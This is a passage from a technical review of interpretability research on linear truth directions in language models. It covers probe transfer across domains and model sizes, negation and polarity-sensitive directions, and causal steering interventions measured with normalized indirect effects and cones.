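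Even these small changes may be noise. MMLU provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for fitting a direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the biology direction was no better at picking the right biology answers than the model's own probabilities, while the ARC-Challenge direction beat those probabilities by 20.4 percentage points. The biology direction is therefore probably a poor estimate, and a poorly estimated direction will have a low cosine with almost any other. The ARC-Challenge result also shows that transfer can succeed when the cosine between two directions is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues report transfer only for their three smallest models, so their results don't show whether it improves with size.

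### Probes trained on many domains

A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a direction specific to its training data even though a more general one exists. Researchers have therefore trained single probes on many domains together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024) used more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal direction may exist, because the probe also worked on other tasks. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, including both kinds of lie, and it did about as well in each domain as the best specialised probe.

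A probe that works in every domain it was trained on need not have found anything that the domains share. Suppose truth in domain k moves activations along its own unit direction uₖ, and that these directions are all orthogonal. The sum

w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K

then scores true statements at +1 and false ones at −1 in every domain, because w·uₖ = 1 for each k. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

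Leaving one domain out of training is therefore a better test, since a sum of unrelated directions would fail on the missing domain. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, accuracy dropped substantially whichever dataset was left out. A more flexible probe, which routed each activation to one of 16 small neural networks, did no better. Liu, Chen and colleagues' more positive result suggests that six datasets may be too few, though the studies also differ in other ways.

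Ying and colleagues provide better evidence for shared directions. They erased from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to judge one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own domain but now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that different groups of domains share different directions, which Ying and colleagues call a spectrum. The erasure would have stopped all transfer if a single direction carried it, and would have changed nothing elsewhere if each domain had only its own direction. The analysis used the 70-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether smaller models share fewer directions.

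*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares model sizes using probes trained on a single dataset and probes trained on several datasets together. The probes first reduce each activation to five numbers, so they test for a small shared subspace rather than a single direction. The table gives AUROCs, and its last two columns are averages over science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

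| Model | TruthfulQA, trained on it | Transfer from TruthfulQA alone | Transfer after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its results mostly reflect older training. Between the two Llama models, transfer from TruthfulQA alone improved by only 0.027, while transfer after joint training improved by 0.070. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a narrow training set can hide a general direction. Qwen2-7B had the best transfer from TruthfulQA alone, at 0.66, barely above that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

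TruthfulQA may be a poor dataset for training probes that need to work on other datasets, because it focuses on misconceptions. Probes trained on it tended to rank HaluEval's hallucinated answers above its correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.18 to 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

### Layers, harder tasks and instructions

Even within a single topic, transfer can depend on how much work it takes to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues built a series of tasks from the same city facts. The easiest use plain statements, their negations and pairs joined by "and". The next task is to judge whether exactly two cities in a list of two are in a given country, which a model can do by checking each city. The harder tasks use longer lists, so the model has to count. A parallel series uses equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", with one, two or three operations.

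In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to negations, conjunctions and two-city lists, but poorly to five-city lists. Training on two-city lists didn't help; the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on them directly. Most of the loss in separability appeared once lists reached three cities. Similarly, an arithmetic probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

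Poulis and colleagues argue that the five-city failure isn't due to a lack of ability, because a probe trained on those lists can partly separate true from false. But the probe's score of 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores on simpler statements, and they did not measure how often the model counts correctly. If it counts unreliably, any probe would have a weaker signal to find. The harder statements are also longer, which may affect the activations at the full stop.

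Transfer in the opposite direction worked much better. A probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain city statements, negations and conjunctions. This is a harder test than transfer between two sets of facts, because judging an equation requires calculation while judging a city statement requires recall.

The choice of layer also changes the result. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on plain city statements separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, but it ranked false negations of those statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked both kinds of statement correctly. Testing only an early layer would therefore suggest that the model has no general truth direction, even though results from a later layer could suggest that it does.

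The prompt also affects the truth direction and how well it transfers between tasks. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions found with these instructions were almost orthogonal to those found from the statements alone, although differently worded instructions gave similar directions. With instructions, transfer from one-operation equations to the simple factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and transfer from two-operation equations, which had been weak, reached 0.96. An irrelevant sentence of the same length changed the directions less and did not improve transfer. Asking the model to judge a statement apparently makes it represent arithmetic and factual truth more similarly, so it would be important to use the same prompt when comparing model sizes.

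The study covers Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The difficulty limit appeared at both sizes in both families. Instructions mainly helped probes trained on arithmetic in the Llama models and probes trained on the list tasks in the Gemma models. Since the largest model has 9 billion parameters, the limit may still shift in models that can count more reliably.

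### How truth directions for different facts relate to one another

Two models could each use several truth directions and still arrange them in the same way. Vicidomini tested this in 14 models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a separate truth axis for each of the 33 CounterFact relations, with each axis fitted to 60 contrast pairs. Each model has 528 cosines, one for every two axes. These cosines can be compared across models, unlike the axes themselves, which belong to different activation spaces.

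A new sample of pairs gives a somewhat different table even for the same model, so the comparison needs a correction. If the tables from two samples correlate at r_A for model A and r_B for model B, the correlation between A's and B's tables should not exceed about √(r_A·r_B). Vicidomini divides the observed correlation by this limit and leaves out relations on which either model's axis has an AUROC of 0.6 or less.

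All 91 pairs of models had a positive corrected correlation, with a mean of 0.80 and a range from 0.49 to 0.98. Models from the same family agreed slightly more (0.86) than models from different ones (0.79). The agreement was close to zero in an early layer, so it must arise as the models process the statements and doesn't simply reflect the words in them.

A shared arrangement doesn't mean that the axes coincide, but two of Vicidomini's other measurements show how close they come. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of the table of cosines. The eigengap

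γ = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁

is 1 if all 33 axes lie along one line and 0 if they are all orthogonal. The second measurement is the share of conflicting triples. Three axes conflict if no choice of which end of each axis to call positive makes all three cosines positive. A model with one truth direction for every relation would have no conflicts.

| Model | Average agreement with other models | Eigengap γ | Conflicting triples |
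|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Granite 1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 30% |
| Granite 3B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B instruct | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2% |

One direction dominates in every model, but none of the three measures improves steadily with size. In Qwen2.5, the eigengap rises sharply from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and then falls slightly. It rises a little in Llama 3.2 and hardly changes in Granite. The last two columns include relations that a model has barely learned. The axes for these relations are mostly noise, so the columns probably understate how closely the reliable axes align. The Gemma models come closest to a single truth direction, and the instruct version comes closer than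 the base version of the same size.

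## Whether the truth direction survives negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but changes few of its words. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negated sentences to argue that existing probes detect something other than truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 33 billion parameters. On statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes were usually less accurate than random guessing.

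Later work explains how this can happen, and some of it finds that the problem is smaller in more capable models. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size, because the choice of layer and the model's training also matter.

### Accuracy below chance

Each probe was a small neural network trained on affirmative statements about every topic except the test topic. In a second round, Levinstein and Herrmann added affirmative statements about the test topic to the training data, along with negated statements about another topic. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten probes at three late layers of the 60-layer model.

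| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Scientific facts, negated | none | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Scientific facts, negated | companies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | none | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Companies, negated | none | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Companies, negated | scientific facts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

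Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could pick up in place of truth, such as "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false, so its accuracy on negated statements would be close to 0.5, since about half of them are true. Accuracy would also be close to 0.5 if "not" pushed every score far in one direction. An accuracy of 0.37 instead suggests a property that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

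In the second round, only about 3% of the training data was negated (550 company statements, against about 16,000 affirmative statements), so a probe could get all the negated statements wrong with little effect on its training accuracy. This weakens a result that looks more damaging than the first round's because the probes had seen negated statements and still did poorly on new ones. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city statements and an equal number of negated ones, the probes improved on negated Spanish translations, a topic absent from the training data.

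The choice of layers may also have hurt. Layers 52 to 60 are near the end of the network, where a model computes its prediction of the next word, and most other studies find truth easier to read around the middle.

### Word association and truth

The four versions of a city statement show what kind of property could mislead a probe. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let the polarity p be +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated.

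| Statement | Truth t | Polarity p | Do the city and country belong together? | t·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | no | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |

The last two columns always agree. A model that represents how closely "Paris" and "France" belong together therefore has a feature equal to t·p, which matches truth in affirmative statements and is its opposite in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark call this feature "close association". It could also be the truth of the sentence with "not" left out, or roughly the probability the model assigns to the text, since the model tends to give false negated statements higher probability than true ones. We can't distinguish these possibilities using only city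 statements and their negations.

When the training data contains only affirmative statements, p is always +1, so t and t·p are equal for every example. No probe can learn from such data which of the two it should track. It will rely on whichever the model represents more strongly, or on a mixture of both.

### General and polarity-sensitive truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a geometric account with two directions. Suppose that both features affect the activation:

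x = t·g + t·p·h + (everything else).

The vector g is the *general* truth direction. Activations of true statements lie further along it than activations of false ones, whether or not the statements are negated. The vector h is the *polarity-sensitive* truth direction, along which the order of true and false statements reverses when they are negated. Despite its name, h doesn't separate affirmative statements from negated ones, because true statements of one kind lie at the same end as false statements of the other.

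To find g and h, take the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, once for each polarity. "Everything else" cancels if it is the same on average for true and false statements, which leaves

d(aff) = 2(g + h) and d(neg) = 2(g − h).

Adding and subtracting the two differences recovers the directions:

d(aff) + d(neg) = 4g and d(aff) − d(neg) = 4h.

One can split any two vectors this way, so the algebra alone is not evidence about language models. The empirical claims are that the same g and h apply across many topics and that h is too large to ignore. Bürger and colleagues found such a plane in Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

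The lengths of g and h decide what an affirmative-only probe does with negated statements, just as the strengths of truth and number order did for "larger than" and "smaller than". If the two are at right angles, a mass-mean probe ranks negated statements correctly when g is longer than h, and in reverse when h is longer. The average score of a negated true statement, divided by that of an affirmative true one, also equals the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions:

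cos(d(aff), d(neg)) = (‖g‖² − ‖h‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖h‖²).

A cosine near −1 means that h dominates, a cosine of 0 means that the two are equally strong, and a cosine near +1 means that h hardly matters.

Vicidomini tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts left out of fitting. Each fact appeared as a true and a false statement, both in affirmative and negated form. The axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction, computed from the sum of the two differences, reached 0.954 on the same negated statements.

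The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If the two differences are equally long, g and h are at right angles and the formula gives

‖h‖² / ‖g‖² = (1 + 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) = 2.4,

so h is about 1.6 times as long as g. That explains why the affirmative probe fails so badly. On its direction, a negated true statement lies on the false side of the centre, at about 40% of the distance at which an affirmative true statement lies on the true side.

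As with the number comparisons in Llama-2-13B, a model may still have a general truth direction when transfer fails. A small model that fails the test may represent association more strongly than truth.

### Opposed and aligned axes

Number comparisons, which don't contain "not", show the change with size most clearly. "Smaller than" reverses "larger than" much as "not" reverses an affirmative statement, and the order of the two numbers corresponds to association. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, the true-false axes for the two phrasings point in opposite directions in Llama-2-13B but in the same direction in Llama-2-70B.

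The cosine between the axes went from close to −1 to clearly positive. But the plots show only the two directions in which activations vary most, and they make the alignment look more complete than it is. In the accuracies Garg lists, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was still close to chance on "smaller than" statements in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A similar change happens across the layers of a single model. In Llama-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and their negations are opposed in early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association, then a more abstract feature that works for both affirmative and negated statements. On this view, larger models get further through the same sequence.

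Poulis and colleagues quantified the turn in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B by measuring what share of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains.

| Layer | General direction g | Polarity-sensitive direction h |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.09 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than h | declining |

If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of g and h, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.6 at layer 7, zero at layer 12, and positive after that. This matches the behaviour of their city probes, which reversed on negated statements in early layers but not in the middle ones.

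Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as a description of a transitional stage rather than a universal property of language models. The two directions still explain why affirmative probes fail, since they account for both the reversal in early layers and its disappearance later. However, one can infer little about a model as a whole from the relative strength of g and h at one layer.

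Relative depth therefore complicates comparisons of model size here too. If the axes turn later in one model than in another, they can look opposed in the first and aligned in the second at the same relative depth, even if they end up fully aligned in both. Marks and Tegmark compared models with 13 and 70 billion parameters using a single layer of each, so their comparison can't rule this out.

### Transfer to negated statements in models of different sizes

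Bao and colleagues ran the most direct test across model sizes, on eight Llama models. They attribute the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann saw to the language model rather than the probing method. The test covers six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical element symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They tried four kinds of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine and a small neural network) and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

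| Model | Topics with successful transfer | Layer read |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 | 12 or 13 of 32 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 | 13 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 | 12 or 13 of 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 | 33 of 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 | 33 of 80 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, all four kinds of probe gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that a simple probe is enough to find them in those models.

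"Success" here only requires an AUROC above 0.5, and a probe at 0.51 would be useless for detecting false statements. In the two-direction account, a mass-mean probe's AUROC on negated statements passes 0.5 roughly where g becomes longer than h, so the table counts the topics on which general truth outweighs association at the chosen layer. Llama-2-7B's score of 0 out of 6 doesn't rule out a good general direction. That direction may be weaker than the association direction, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

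If anything, using the same facts for training and testing lowers the AUROC, because a probe that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would classify the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

The table supports an effect of size within Llama 2, where Meta trained both models on the same amount of text and the count rises from 0 to 4. But the count rises just as much from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, which are nearly the same size. Bao and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and found that transfer succeeded on four topics and barely succeeded on scientific facts, so seven billion parameters are evidently enough when the training is better. In Llama 3.1, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only one topic, and instruction training adds another. The threshold is so coarse that a difference of one topic could come from an AUROC moving from 0.49 to 0.51.

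The results for LLaMA 30B also fit poorly with a simple effect of size. Probes on LLaMA 30B did worse than chance on negated facts, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-2-13B. The tests of the two models used different layers, statements and training topics, so their results don't contradict each other outright.

The choice of layer probably explains part of Bao and colleagues' pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used the variance ratio to choose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found g and h equally strong in the instruct version. Some topics should therefore fall just above 0.5 and others just below, and four out of six did. For Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak on only one topic, so the choice of layer was close to arbitrary. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the chosen layer is 41% of the way through, slightly deeper than the 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, which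 could favour the larger models if the axes turn at about the same relative depth.

Small models do much better when tested at many layers. Poulis and colleagues found consistently strong transfer among plain city statements, their negations and pairs joined by "and" in all four of their models, which range from 2 to 9 billion parameters. A model with 2 billion parameters can therefore have a truth direction that survives negation, at least for cities and at a suitable layer. Bao and colleagues' broader range of topics might reveal differences between sizes that city statements don't, but nobody in these studies tested many topics at every layer of small and large models.

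If h fades in more capable models, methods that estimate g and h separately should lose their advantage there. Bao and colleagues found signs of this. As capability increased, the direction fitted to affirmative statements agreed better with the general one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues and a plain mass-mean probe gave similar score distributions on yes/no questions about a passage of text.

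### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Sentences with "and" or "or" are more demanding for a model than sentences with "not", since it has to judge two claims and combine the results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs from the same topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic for both connectives. The scores were clearly lower for "or" on animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations. More capable Llama models did better.

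This threshold is even less demanding for pairs than it is for negation. Marks and Tegmark built their conjunctions so that each part is true with probability 1/√2, or 0.71, which makes half of the conjunctions true. Consider a probe that ignores the connective and registers only whether the second part is true. In a true conjunction the second part is always true, and in a false one it is true 41% of the time. The probe's AUROC is

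0.59 + ½ × 0.41 = 0.79,

where the second term counts ties as half. Their disjunctions, in which each part is true with probability 0.29, give the same figure. A probe that added up the truth of the two parts would do better still. It would score every true conjunction at two and every false one at one or zero, for an AUROC of 1.0. On disjunctions it would also reach 1.0, because the false ones have no true part and the others have at least one.

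High scores on conjunctions and disjunctions show that probes can still detect truth in longer sentences, but not that the model has applied "and" or "or". Statements with one true and one false part can test this, because "and" makes them false and "or" makes them true, while a probe that only adds up the parts would give both the same score. The weaker results on "or" hint that the probes respond to more than a sum, since a sum should work equally well for both connectives. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret.

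In Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2-13B, true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than true and false single statements do. This fits the idea that combining claims takes additional computation. A larger model with more layers might have more room for that computation, but plots of one model can't test this.

### Is the general direction an elementary feature?

The general direction earns its name by surviving one change, the insertion of "not". The affirmative direction also looked general until someone tested it on negated statements, and the same could happen to g. Suppose that f is +1 for statements in English and −1 for statements in French, and that the model represents both truth and the product t·f:

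x = t·g₁ + t·f·g₂ + (everything else).

In English data f is always +1, so adding the affirmative and negated differences yields g₁ + g₂, which is then taken as the general truth direction. If g₂ were longer than g₁, true and false French statements would appear in reverse order along this direction. The same argument applies to any other property that stays constant in the training data, such as the way a sentence ends.

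Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might track instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" or "accepted by the scientific community". All of these match the labels in any dataset that people can label with confidence. Researchers can rule out some of them with better data, but they can't rule out all of them even in principle, because separating truth from consensus requires statements on which the two differ, and people dispute the labels of those statements.

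Bürger and colleagues defend the general direction, g, with experiments. They fitted it to simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and it still worked on new topics, new sentence forms and sentences with other end punctuation. These results make it less likely that g depends on topic, sentence form or end punctuation. They don't show that g is a single feature that the model uses, and Bürger has acknowledged that g could be a combination of other features.

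Two results suggest that the direction obtained by adding d(aff) and d(neg) may have no special status in the model, even though it classifies negated statements well. First, g and h together explain only about two-thirds of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the rest could come from directions that serve only certain topics. Second, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) identifies multi-dimensional cones in several model families, meaning sets of directions formed by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. Shifting activations within these cones reliably flips the models' answers to factual statements, so the summed direction may be only one of many that can do this.

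## Whether larger models use the truth direction in their answers

A probe can perfectly separate true from false statements along a direction that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that uses the second number would classify every statement correctly, but changing that number would not change any of the model's answers.

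To test whether a model uses the truth direction to produce its answers, researchers add a multiple of that direction to an activation, or subtract it, then run the later layers on the result and measure how the answer changes.

### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models two labelled Spanish translations, then an unlabelled one followed by "This statement is:". They recorded PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. They then shifted the activations at the end of the unlabelled statement, adding the direction θ if it was false and subtracting θ if it was true. The directions came from probes trained on other datasets. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is

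NIE(false→true) = (PD\*(false) − PD(false)) / (PD(true) − PD(false)),

NIE(true→false) = (PD\*(true) − PD(true)) / (PD(false) − PD(true)),

where each PD is an average over statements and the star marks the average after the shift. An NIE of 0 means that the shift did nothing. An NIE of 1 means that the model labels shifted statements as confidently as it labels genuine statements of the opposite kind. Here is a case with invented probabilities:

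| Statements | P(TRUE) | P(FALSE) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, unshifted | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| False, unshifted | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| False, after adding θ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True, after subtracting θ | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.40 |

The effect from false to true is (0.20 + 0.50) / 1.20 = 0.58, and the effect from true to false is (−0.40 − 0.70) / (−1.20) = 0.92.

The sum of the two effects is also informative, because

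sum = 1 + (PD\*(false) − PD\*(true)) / (PD(true) − PD(false)).

If the shifts only destroyed the information about truth, the model would treat true and false statements alike and the two effects would add up to exactly 1, so an effect of 0.5 in each direction proves little. In the example the sum is 1.5, so the model now calls the false statements true more readily than the true ones. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) regards this two-way test as more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy. The test doesn't rule out a direction that simply makes the model say "TRUE", although Marks and Tegmark took their directions from plain statements that didn't ask for a verdict.

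### Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters

The table shows the effects that Marks and Tegmark measured, with the sums added.

| Trained on | Probe | 13B false→true | 13B true→false | 13B sum | 70B false→true | 70B true→false | 70B sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| Cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
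| Cities and negations | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Cities and negations | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.82 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Cities and negations | contrast-consistent | 0.31 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.51 |
| Larger than | logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.57 |
| Larger than | mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.68 |
| Larger than, smaller than | logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
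| Larger than, smaller than | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.69 |
| Larger than, smaller than | contrast-consistent | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Likely text | logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Likely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The 13-billion-parameter model was using a truth direction that logistic regression on city statements missed. The mass-mean direction from the same statements had effects of 0.77 one way and 0.90 the other way in this model, against 0.58 and 0.89 in the larger one. With logistic regression, the effects were only 0.13 and 0.19 in the smaller model, against 0.55 and 0.99 in the larger one. Logistic regression alone would therefore suggest that the truth direction hardly matters in the smaller model and matters a great deal in the larger one.

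The scaling of the shifts may explain part of this. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, the shift is the full difference Δ between the two class averages, while for a logistic probe it is only the projection of Δ onto the probe's direction. If that direction lies at an angle φ to Δ, the logistic shift's component along Δ has length ‖Δ‖cos²φ. If the effect on the answer were proportional to movement along Δ alone, the logistic effect would be cos²φ times the mass-mean effect.

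For the city probes in the smaller model, the ratios are 0.17 and 0.21, which would correspond to an angle of about 65 degrees. In the larger model, the two probes have similar effects, as they would if their directions nearly coincided. That would fit the earlier evidence that truth accounts for more of the variation in larger models, since logistic regression would then have less unrelated variation to cancel and would tilt less from Δ. If so, the growth reflects a change in the direction logistic regression finds more than a change in what the model uses. Measuring the angle in both models would test this explanation.

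The comparison may also understate the effects in the 70-billion-parameter model. This model does not gather information about Spanish translations at the full stop, so the shift may miss some of the places where the model holds the information.

In the larger model, every truth direction works better for changing answers from true to false (0.89 to 1.03) than from false to true (0.54 to 0.81). These effects might be more similar if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) fitted separate probes for "true" and "false" in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the two directions were not exact opposites.

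### Directions taken from likely text

The last two rows of the table come from the control set of likely and unlikely text, which is a poor training set for detecting truth. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from this set had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The direction from the mixed number comparisons had effects of only 0.26 and 0.53, although it classifies translations with more than 95% accuracy.

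Marks and Tegmark point to the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish translations. Making a statement seem more plausible could therefore have much the same effect in this test as making it seem true. Intervening on negated translations could separate the two effects, because true statements there tend to be improbable.

Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the mass-mean probe more accurate on translations but weakened its effect in switching verdicts from false to true (from 0.71 to 0.26 in the smaller model). Under the earlier two-feature account, both training sets give the same truth component, so the effect shouldn't have changed. The component that the "smaller than" statements cancel must have been influencing the verdicts too, perhaps because it reflects something like plausibility, such as whether the parts of a statement fit together.

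In the 70-billion-parameter model, the sum for the likely-text direction falls to 0.95, while every truth direction has a sum of at least 1.47. A loss of information alone could produce a sum of 0.95, so the larger model's answers seem to depend on something more specific than plausibility. This comparison is better evidence for an effect of size than the logistic rows, because the mass-mean method is the same at both sizes, but it comes from only two models and one kind of statement.

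### Cones of truth directions

A model might use several directions at once. *From Directions to Cones* looked for them in instruct versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. A cone consists of all the non-negative mixtures of a few perpendicular unit vectors,

v = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

leaving out zero. The search adjusts the vectors until they meet three aims. Adding one should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement. Removing it from every activation, by replacing x with x − (v·x)v, should make the model answer "No" to a true one. Neither change should much affect its responses to unrelated instructions.

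The researchers then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured the switching rate, the percentage of the model's correct answers that became wrong after the intervention.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
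| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

A single direction is enough to control the answers at every model size, but more directions work in the larger models. Five-dimensional cones remain effective in the three larger models and often fail in the two smaller ones. However, larger models have wider activations, which give the search more room to find directions that work.

These directions may represent answering "Yes" rather than truth. A direction for answering "Yes" would meet the first two aims just as well, since adding it would produce "Yes" and removing it would produce "No". The interventions worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When the researchers let the models use any word, some replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions aren't tied to particular English words, but an abstract yes/no direction could also produce these replies.

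The cones also have little in common with the directions that probes find. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means. The other vectors had cosine similarities of around 10⁻⁹, which is far closer to zero than chance would produce, so the search procedure must have made them perpendicular to the difference of means.

### How hard to push

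Comparing the strength of shifts across models requires a common unit. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance of a single number in an activation is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a shift that overwhelms the first model would barely affect the second. They therefore compare directions using shifts that change next-token predictions after neutral sentences by the same amount. Directions closer to the difference of means still steered better than the best probes, so longer shifts probably don't fully explain the advantage of mass-mean directions in Llama-2-13B.

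*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) added a truth direction to three Pythia models, using the same scaling coefficient for each. This changed the output on 60% of prompts at 410 million parameters, 30% at 1 billion and 20% at 2.8 billion. The paper counts the unchanged outputs as already reasonable. But trends with size are hard to interpret without a unit for comparing the strength of the push across models, because the same coefficient may be a weaker push in a larger model. A changed output also isn't necessarily more truthful.

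Small models may also be easier to disturb in any direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shifted activations along a probe direction for the model's eventual yes/no answer, and along a perpendicular direction as a control. The difference in effect was greatest in the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probe direction worked at all sizes, but the larger models were more resistant to the perpendicular one. Without such a control, researchers could mistake a small model's general sensitivity for use of the truth direction.

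In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) steered four newer instruct models along mass-mean directions on eight datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of answers that switched, using the best layer and steering strength for each dataset. "Context" means background text about the statement.

| Model | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 100 | 100 |
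| Qwen3-4B | 45–100 | 11–100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71–100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98–100 | 100 |

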